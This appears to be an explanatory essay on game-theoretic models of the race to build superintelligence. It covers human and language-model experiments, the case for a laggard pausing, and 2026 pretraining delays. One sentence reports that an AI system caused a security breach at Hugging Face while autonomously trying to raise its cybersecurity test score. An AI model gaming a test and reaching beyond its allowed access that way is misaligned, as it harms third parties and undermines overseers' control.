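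Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They hadn't planned these analyses in advance, so the findings need confirmation.

The strongest pattern was that people tended to copy their rival's previous choice. In the fullest analysis, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round was 0.607, so a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after both had played Safe would choose it about 65% of the time if the rival had played Unsafe instead. This doesn't prove that one choice caused the other, but it gives a careful player some reason to show its restraint from the start.

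The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43% (coefficient −0.296). This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. The effect seems to disappear or reverse when a player had just chosen Unsafe, because the coefficient then rises by 0.466. In a simpler analysis that didn't separate these situations, race position had no clear effect.

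Winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Some gap was almost inevitable, because each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so the player who makes more of them always wins. The same rule makes it hard to study the effect of being behind, because people who like taking risks tend to end up ahead. This could hide a real tendency for players who are behind to take more risks to catch up.

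The experiment also left out the possibility of a shared disaster. Only the winner could suffer a setback, and that setback did not harm the other player. A player who was far behind could therefore choose Unsafe at almost no risk. In a real AI race, a laggard would suffer from any disaster it caused, so it might be more careful than these players.

### What language models do in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the two-player race with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, compared with 56% for people.

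Models with similar averages could follow very different rules. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, almost as often as people did, but its rival's last choice was a poor predictor of its next one. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano rarely chose it at any level of risk. People were more varied than any single model, and their choices overlapped with those of several models.

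Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the instructions described the company's boss as someone who liked risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal occurred because choosing Unsafe put players in the lead, as in the experiment with people. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same whatever its position.

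The description of the boss mattered far more than race position. Among the models tested this way, changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own attitudes to risk, by contrast, were almost unrelated to how they played.

Some models may not have followed the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a round only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. In another test, the letters P and Q replaced the words Safe and Unsafe, and the model's choices changed depending on which letter meant Safe.

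Newer and larger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but their answers could still depend on how someone describes the situation. A company or government that asks a model whether to cut corners should word the question several ways and ask more than one model before giving the answer any weight.

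## Stopping first when the race endangers everyone

A laggard can make a race more dangerous without winning it, because the leader may cut back on safety to stay ahead. The argument for "pausing from behind" is that a laggard with no chance of building superintelligence first should stop and make sure the leader knows it has stopped, because this gives the leader time to be careful and doesn't change who wins.

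Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader will cause a disaster, and a long pause would cut this to 15%. If the laggard thinks its own halt has a 10% chance of leading to such a pause, stopping reduces the chance of disaster by half a percentage point. The laggard loses nothing by stopping, so it should stop even if it thinks the leader is very unlikely to respond and a disaster is unlikely.

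Similar reasoning applies to the leader. If it will win whatever happens, it may as well win safely. It can pause for as long as the laggard stays out of the race, and resume if the laggard starts racing again.

### The conditions

The laggard should stop if four things are true.

- It can't reach superintelligence first if both sides keep going at their current speed.
- The leader won't slow down enough by itself for the laggard to overtake it.
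- The laggard would rather survive under a victorious leader than suffer a disaster.
- Whoever builds superintelligence first will control everyone else, so second place is worth nothing.

The leader should pause in response if three more things are true.

- It knows that the laggard has stopped, and would know if it started again.
- The laggard couldn't catch up after restarting, as long as the leader restarted too.
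- No breakthrough during the pause could let the laggard catch up.

A laggard usually has some small chance of winning. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a disaster −90, and the chance of disaster is 20% whoever wins. Each percentage point of the laggard's chance of winning is then worth 0.16 to it. If stopping has a 10% chance of getting the leader to reduce the risk from 20% to 15%, it is worth 0.4, so the laggard should stop if its chance of winning is below 2.5%. If the leader has a 50% chance of responding, that threshold rises to 12.5%.

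### Where the argument fails

The most common problem with stopping first is probably that second place is worth something. A country might be able to defend itself with an AI system slightly worse than the leader's, and a company might be able to sell one. Developers of open-weight models already compete from several months behind. A laggard in this position loses benefits by stopping, even if it has no hope of coming first.

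The argument also fails if the laggard fears the leader more than it fears a disaster. A government that expects a victorious rival to enslave or destroy it gains nothing by making that victory safer. The leader might change the laggard's mind with a believable promise to share the benefits of AI, but such promises are hard to enforce.

A third problem is that the laggard might restart in secret. If the leader can't rule this out, it has a reason to keep racing, and the laggard will have given up its chance of winning for nothing. Even an honest laggard could become dangerous to the leader if a new method discovered during the pause made the leader's head start worthless.

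All this becomes harder with more laggards, because every one of them has to stop. If each of four laggards independently has an 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is only 41%.

A leader could try to persuade laggards to stop by racing so fast that they lose hope of catching up, but that would be very dangerous if they kept going anyway. Exaggerating its lead could also backfire, since the laggards will want evidence that is hard to fake and will trust the leader less if they catch it bluffing. It would be safer for the leader to show the laggards how it would treat them if it won.

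### A laggard that could still win

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. A pause is temporary, so a paused state can still win, and would do so safely. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, but acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain.

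A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a disaster is worth −C to both sides. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the gap in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Racing against a paused rival has the same effect on a state's chance of winning as 0.15 more capability.

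With a gap of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.2 and a winner's advantage of 1 (which makes a safe loss worth 0), the laggard has a 27% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. Its chance rises to 44% if only the laggard races and falls to 15% if only the leader does.

If the leader has paused, the laggard can pause too and expect 0.27, or race and expect

0.44 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

These are equal when C is about 1.57. If a disaster would do more harm than that, the laggard should join the pause. When the leader is racing, the laggard should pause only if C is above 3.63, because pausing alone reduces its chance of winning and still leaves it exposed to the leader's mistakes. Once C reaches 0.70, the leader should pause regardless of what the laggard does.

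Roussel and colleagues divide the possible situations into four "worlds". In *Preemption*, both sides race. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses but the laggard races to overtake it. In *Trust*, a stag hunt, each side will pause if it expects the other to. In *Safe Harmony*, both sides pause. The table shows which world applies at a gap of 0.2.

| Cost of a disaster (C) | Leader's best choice | Laggard's best choice | World |
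|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | Pause only if the laggard does | Race | Preemption |
| 0.70 to 1.57 | Pause | Race | Subversion |
| 1.57 to 3.63 | Pause | Pause only if the leader does | Safe Harmony |
| Above 3.63 | Pause | Pause | Safe Harmony |

Trust is missing because it occurs only when the two sides are closely matched. If they are equal and the other figures are unchanged, it occurs when C is between about 0.76 and 2.16.

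The earlier example with payoffs of 10, −10 and −90 has a C of 4, which is high enough for the laggard to pause alone. Someone who thinks a disaster could mean human extinction might set C much higher.

The laggard is easier to persuade if losing is less bad. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, it joins a paused leader when C is above 0.80, and pauses alone when C is above 2.24. It is harder to persuade if everyone is more certain about what it takes to build superintelligence. With W back at 1 and the uncertainty halved to 0.1, those thresholds rise to 3.56 and 16.4, because racing then improves its chances much more.

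Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as very costly, which would make a pause more likely. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government's estimate of C is above the threshold. Two of the seven researchers are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though anyone can check the mathematics.

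### Can both arguments be right?

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard is harder to persuade to stop than the leader, which seems to contradict the case for pausing from behind. The conclusions differ because a laggard with a 27% chance of winning has something to lose by stopping, and because the two states choose at the same time, so neither can influence the other by going first.

The following calculations use Roussel and colleagues' formulas but are not in their paper. Suppose the gap is 1 instead of 0.2. The laggard then has only a 0.7% chance of winning if both sides race. Under the formulas, racing is still its better response to a racing leader unless C is above 5.3. But if C is 1, pausing would lower the laggard's expected payoff by only 0.002, because it was very unlikely to win anyway. If the leader then paused too, the laggard would gain 0.153. Pausing is therefore justified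 if it has even a 1.3% chance of making the leader pause.

However, under the formulas, a leader this far ahead should pause whatever the laggard does, so a leader that is still racing must see the situation differently. If it overestimates the laggard, seeing the laggard halt could change its mind. If it is worried about a third competitor, or thinks racing is safe, the laggard's halt may make no difference.

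A halt can have a clearer effect when the race is closer. The table lists the expected payoffs, with the leader's first, when the gap is 0.2 and C is 0.5.

| | Laggard races | Laggard pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Leader races | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.66, 0.08 |
| Leader pauses | 0.53, 0.34 | 0.73, 0.27 |

Whatever the leader does, the laggard does better by racing, so the leader races too, and the laggard's payoff is 0.15. But if the laggard could commit to pausing first, the leader would do better to pause as well, and the laggard's payoff would rise to 0.27. As in a lottery contest, the weaker side gains by moving first and holding back. The commitment has to be firm, because once the leader has paused, the laggard could raise its payoff to 0.34 by racing again.

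With these figures, the laggard changes the leader's best choice by stopping only if the gap between them is between about 0.06 and 0.23. If the gap is smaller, the leader races even when the laggard has paused, and if it is larger, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does. So a laggard that is very far behind loses the least by stopping, but it may also have the least influence on a leader that understands its own position.

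All of this depends on a very simple model. Roussel and colleagues note that it has only two players, who choose once and agree on how bad a disaster would be. It also assumes that the race ends when someone wins, but a defeated state might later build its own superintelligence and cause a disaster.

### How one stop can lead to another

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) look more closely at why a company might stop after seeing its rival stop. In their model, two equal companies improve their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop permanently. Better technology raises a company's profits and lowers its rival's, but it also adds a risk of disaster, which would end both companies' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced company's technology and disappears once both have stopped.

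Once one company has stopped, the other should continue only while the growth rate of its profits is higher than the yearly risk of a disaster that would wipe them out. If continuing would increase its profits at a rate of 30% a year, and the risk of disaster is 40% a year, it should stop.

Suppose both are still racing at that point. Each would like to stop if the other did. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, either can stop first, knowing that the other will then have no reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither company will go beyond the point where this becomes true. One may stop earlier, and the other then carries on for a while but still stops before that point.

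The companies in the model start out equal, so the result doesn't directly cover a company that is behind. But one example suggests that a company far ahead may have less reason to continue. In that example, a company's profits grow each year by 30% plus the percentage of the market it doesn't yet have. A company with half the market would therefore continue until the risk reached 80% a year, while one with 90% would stop at 40%.

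#### When the other side is slow to notice

A company that stops first takes a risk if its rival doesn't notice straight away. Until the rival notices, it keeps taking the first company's customers, and a disaster can still happen. If noticing would take too long, both companies may race forever, even though each would stop if it knew the other had. In this model, racing forever makes a disaster certain.

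If each company can see soon enough that the other has stopped, every equilibrium ends with both stopping. But each would still rather stop second, because it can earn a little more while waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped. They may therefore continue slightly past the point where they should have stopped. On average, the extra time is roughly proportional to the delay in noticing a stop.

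#### When neither side trusts the other

A company may also worry that its rival will never stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25% a year, and a disaster would probably happen within a year. Future profits lose value at 10% a year. If it takes two years on average to notice that a rival has stopped, their formulas give the following results.

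| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both always race until there is a disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | They may stop at the same time, but may also race forever, because neither will go first |
| Above about 17% | Stopping first is worthwhile if the alternative is to race forever |

If each company thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing to stop, two companies that are both willing to stop have at most about a 4% chance of racing forever. These requirements are low partly because racing is so dangerous in this example that trying to end the race is worthwhile even if it is unlikely to work.

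When trust is low, a small improvement in monitoring could make things worse, even if a larger one would help. Suppose each company thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If it takes three years to notice that a rival has stopped, they can agree to stop on the same day, and neither gains by waiting to see whether the other does. If the delay falls to one year, waiting becomes more attractive and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about six months.

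The results also depend on companies being unable to restart after they stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if companies can restart, the threat of doing so might lead both to stop earlier, but it could also keep a dangerous race going. A halt could also backfire if the risk depended on how many companies were near the front, because one company's exit would make the race safer for the other, which might then continue for longer.

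### Why a follower might keep racing

In a later paper, the follower does the opposite of pausing while behind. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed whenever they like while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is a risk of disaster only when the more advanced company's AI exceeds what safety research can handle. The risk grows with that gap and continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

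Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which the companies slow down without outside enforcement. A company that is behind develops AI as fast as it can until it catches up. The leader waits for it, sometimes after racing a little further. Once they are level, both advance at the speed of safety research. But if the leader is already too far beyond what is safe, it may race forever.

The follower keeps racing because catching up increases its profit without adding danger, since only the more advanced company's AI creates risk. Slowing down would also make the leader less willing to wait, presumably because the leader would have a larger lead to give up.

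This case differs from pausing from behind because no company wins the race outright. Each company earns profits for as long as it avoids disaster, so second place is worth having and the leader can safely let the follower catch up. If the first company to build superintelligence would control everything, the leader could not safely wait for its rival. The follower's decision therefore depends heavily on whether the companies are competing for a lasting market or for permanent control.

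Whether the companies slow down depends on the risk. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's profits at a rate of 60% a year, and that a rival doing the same lowers them at a rate of 40% a year. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the risk is the same at any distance beyond the safe level.

| Speed of safety research, compared with the fastest possible AI development | Only racing is stable if the yearly risk is below | Only slowing down is stable if the yearly risk is above |
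|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 48% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 80% | 4% | 12% |

Between the two figures, the companies may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. A company gains nothing by slowing down alone if its rival is determined to race. Faster safety research lowers both figures because the companies then don't have to slow down as much to match its pace.

Secrecy makes slowing down harder. A company may have powerful models that nobody else will hear about for months, so it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle row of the table, if future profits lose value at 30% a year and the risk is 20% a year, an agreement to slow down can hold even when each company learns about the other's models nearly three years late. When the risk is 12%, the agreement holds only if that delay is no more than about six months. When the risk is above 30%, the delay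 no longer matters, because each company would rather slow down anyway.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten this delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. METR, which tests advanced AI, is one organisation that could do this. A laggard could use the same method to show that it has stopped.

### Developers' halts in 2026

Several leading developers have said they would like to slow down if others did. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI when necessary. It notes that companies and countries all face pressure not to slow down alone.

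Some companies have nevertheless halted or delayed part of their work. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had paused training after a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach happened while an AI system was autonomously trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next generation of AI. Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its AI to safety-related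 work. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment (AI that does what people intend) and was not responding to any incident.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks a very substantial delay, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But a company can delay one training run without delaying AI progress as much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

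Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The table compares estimates of what these measures would achieve. The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers keep observing them as AI research speeds up.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
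|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Waiting 60 days or more | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later, for a wait of 60 days |

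*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that the waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Its estimates also come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm Lifland's. Still, it seems clear that a company can stop something conspicuous while most of its research continues, so a rival would be right to check what has actually stopped before responding.

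These halts don't test the argument for pausing from behind, because OpenAI and Anthropic are at or near the front and each had its own reasons for slowing down. A company only a few months behind may think it can still win, and the leader may worry that this rival could catch up after a pause. The argument applies to a company or country that is much further behind and has little to gain from second place.

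The leader may also have reason to stop first. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, the United States should continue as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei opposes stopping altogether, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The two-player models support Lifland's plan only if China would notice the pause and respond. A six-week delay to one company's training run is unlikely to show whether China would do either.

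A report summarised by Fudan University argues that one laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without making AI much safer, and that leading laboratories in several countries should pause together, with verification. This is a strong objection to stopping first when several developers are close to the lead. It is weaker for a developer that is already far behind, but its stopping may also achieve little.

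Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic also said leading laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down. Anthropic's later delay is some evidence that it did, but his doubt shows how easily a rival could dismiss a company's promises.

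### What a laggard should check before stopping

- **Its chance of winning.** The laggard should include long shots and breakthroughs, not just its chance of catching up by doing the same research as the leader. A 2% chance may be worth giving up for a safer race, but a 27% chance usually isn't unless the leader is likely to respond or a disaster would be much worse than losing.
- **What it would lose besides first place.** This includes sales, useful discoveries and the ability to defend itself. It may be able to keep some of these by continuing to sell and improve the uses of its existing models while it stops building more powerful ones.
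- **How the leader would treat it.** If the laggard is afraid of the leader, it should try to get something that the leader can't take back, such as a copy of a model, before it stops.
- **Why the leader is racing.** The laggard's halt will help most if the leader is racing because of the laggard. If another rival is just as close, the laggard should try to arrange for both of them to stop.
- **What the leader would do with the time.** A leader that kept developing AI at full speed would make the halt pointless. The laggard can ask it to say in advance what it would pause and what safety work it would do.
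- **Whether the leader can see the halt.** An announcement is weak evidence. Outside evaluators with access to the laggard's staff and computers would be much better, especially if they could quickly report any attempt to restart.
- **How hard it would be to restart.** The halt has to be firm enough to convince the leader, but the laggard may want a way back if the leader doesn't respond. It could agree to stay out for a fixed period and extend this only while the leader keeps its side of the deal. In the meantime, it could commit its chips to running existing models for customers, so that it couldn't suddenly use them all for training.

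If the laggard is unsure about several of these, it can offer to stop on a set date if the leader agrees to pause on the same day. The laggard loses little if the leader refuses. But the offer may achieve less than stopping unconditionally, because a leader that doubts the laggard's sincerity can ignore the offer.
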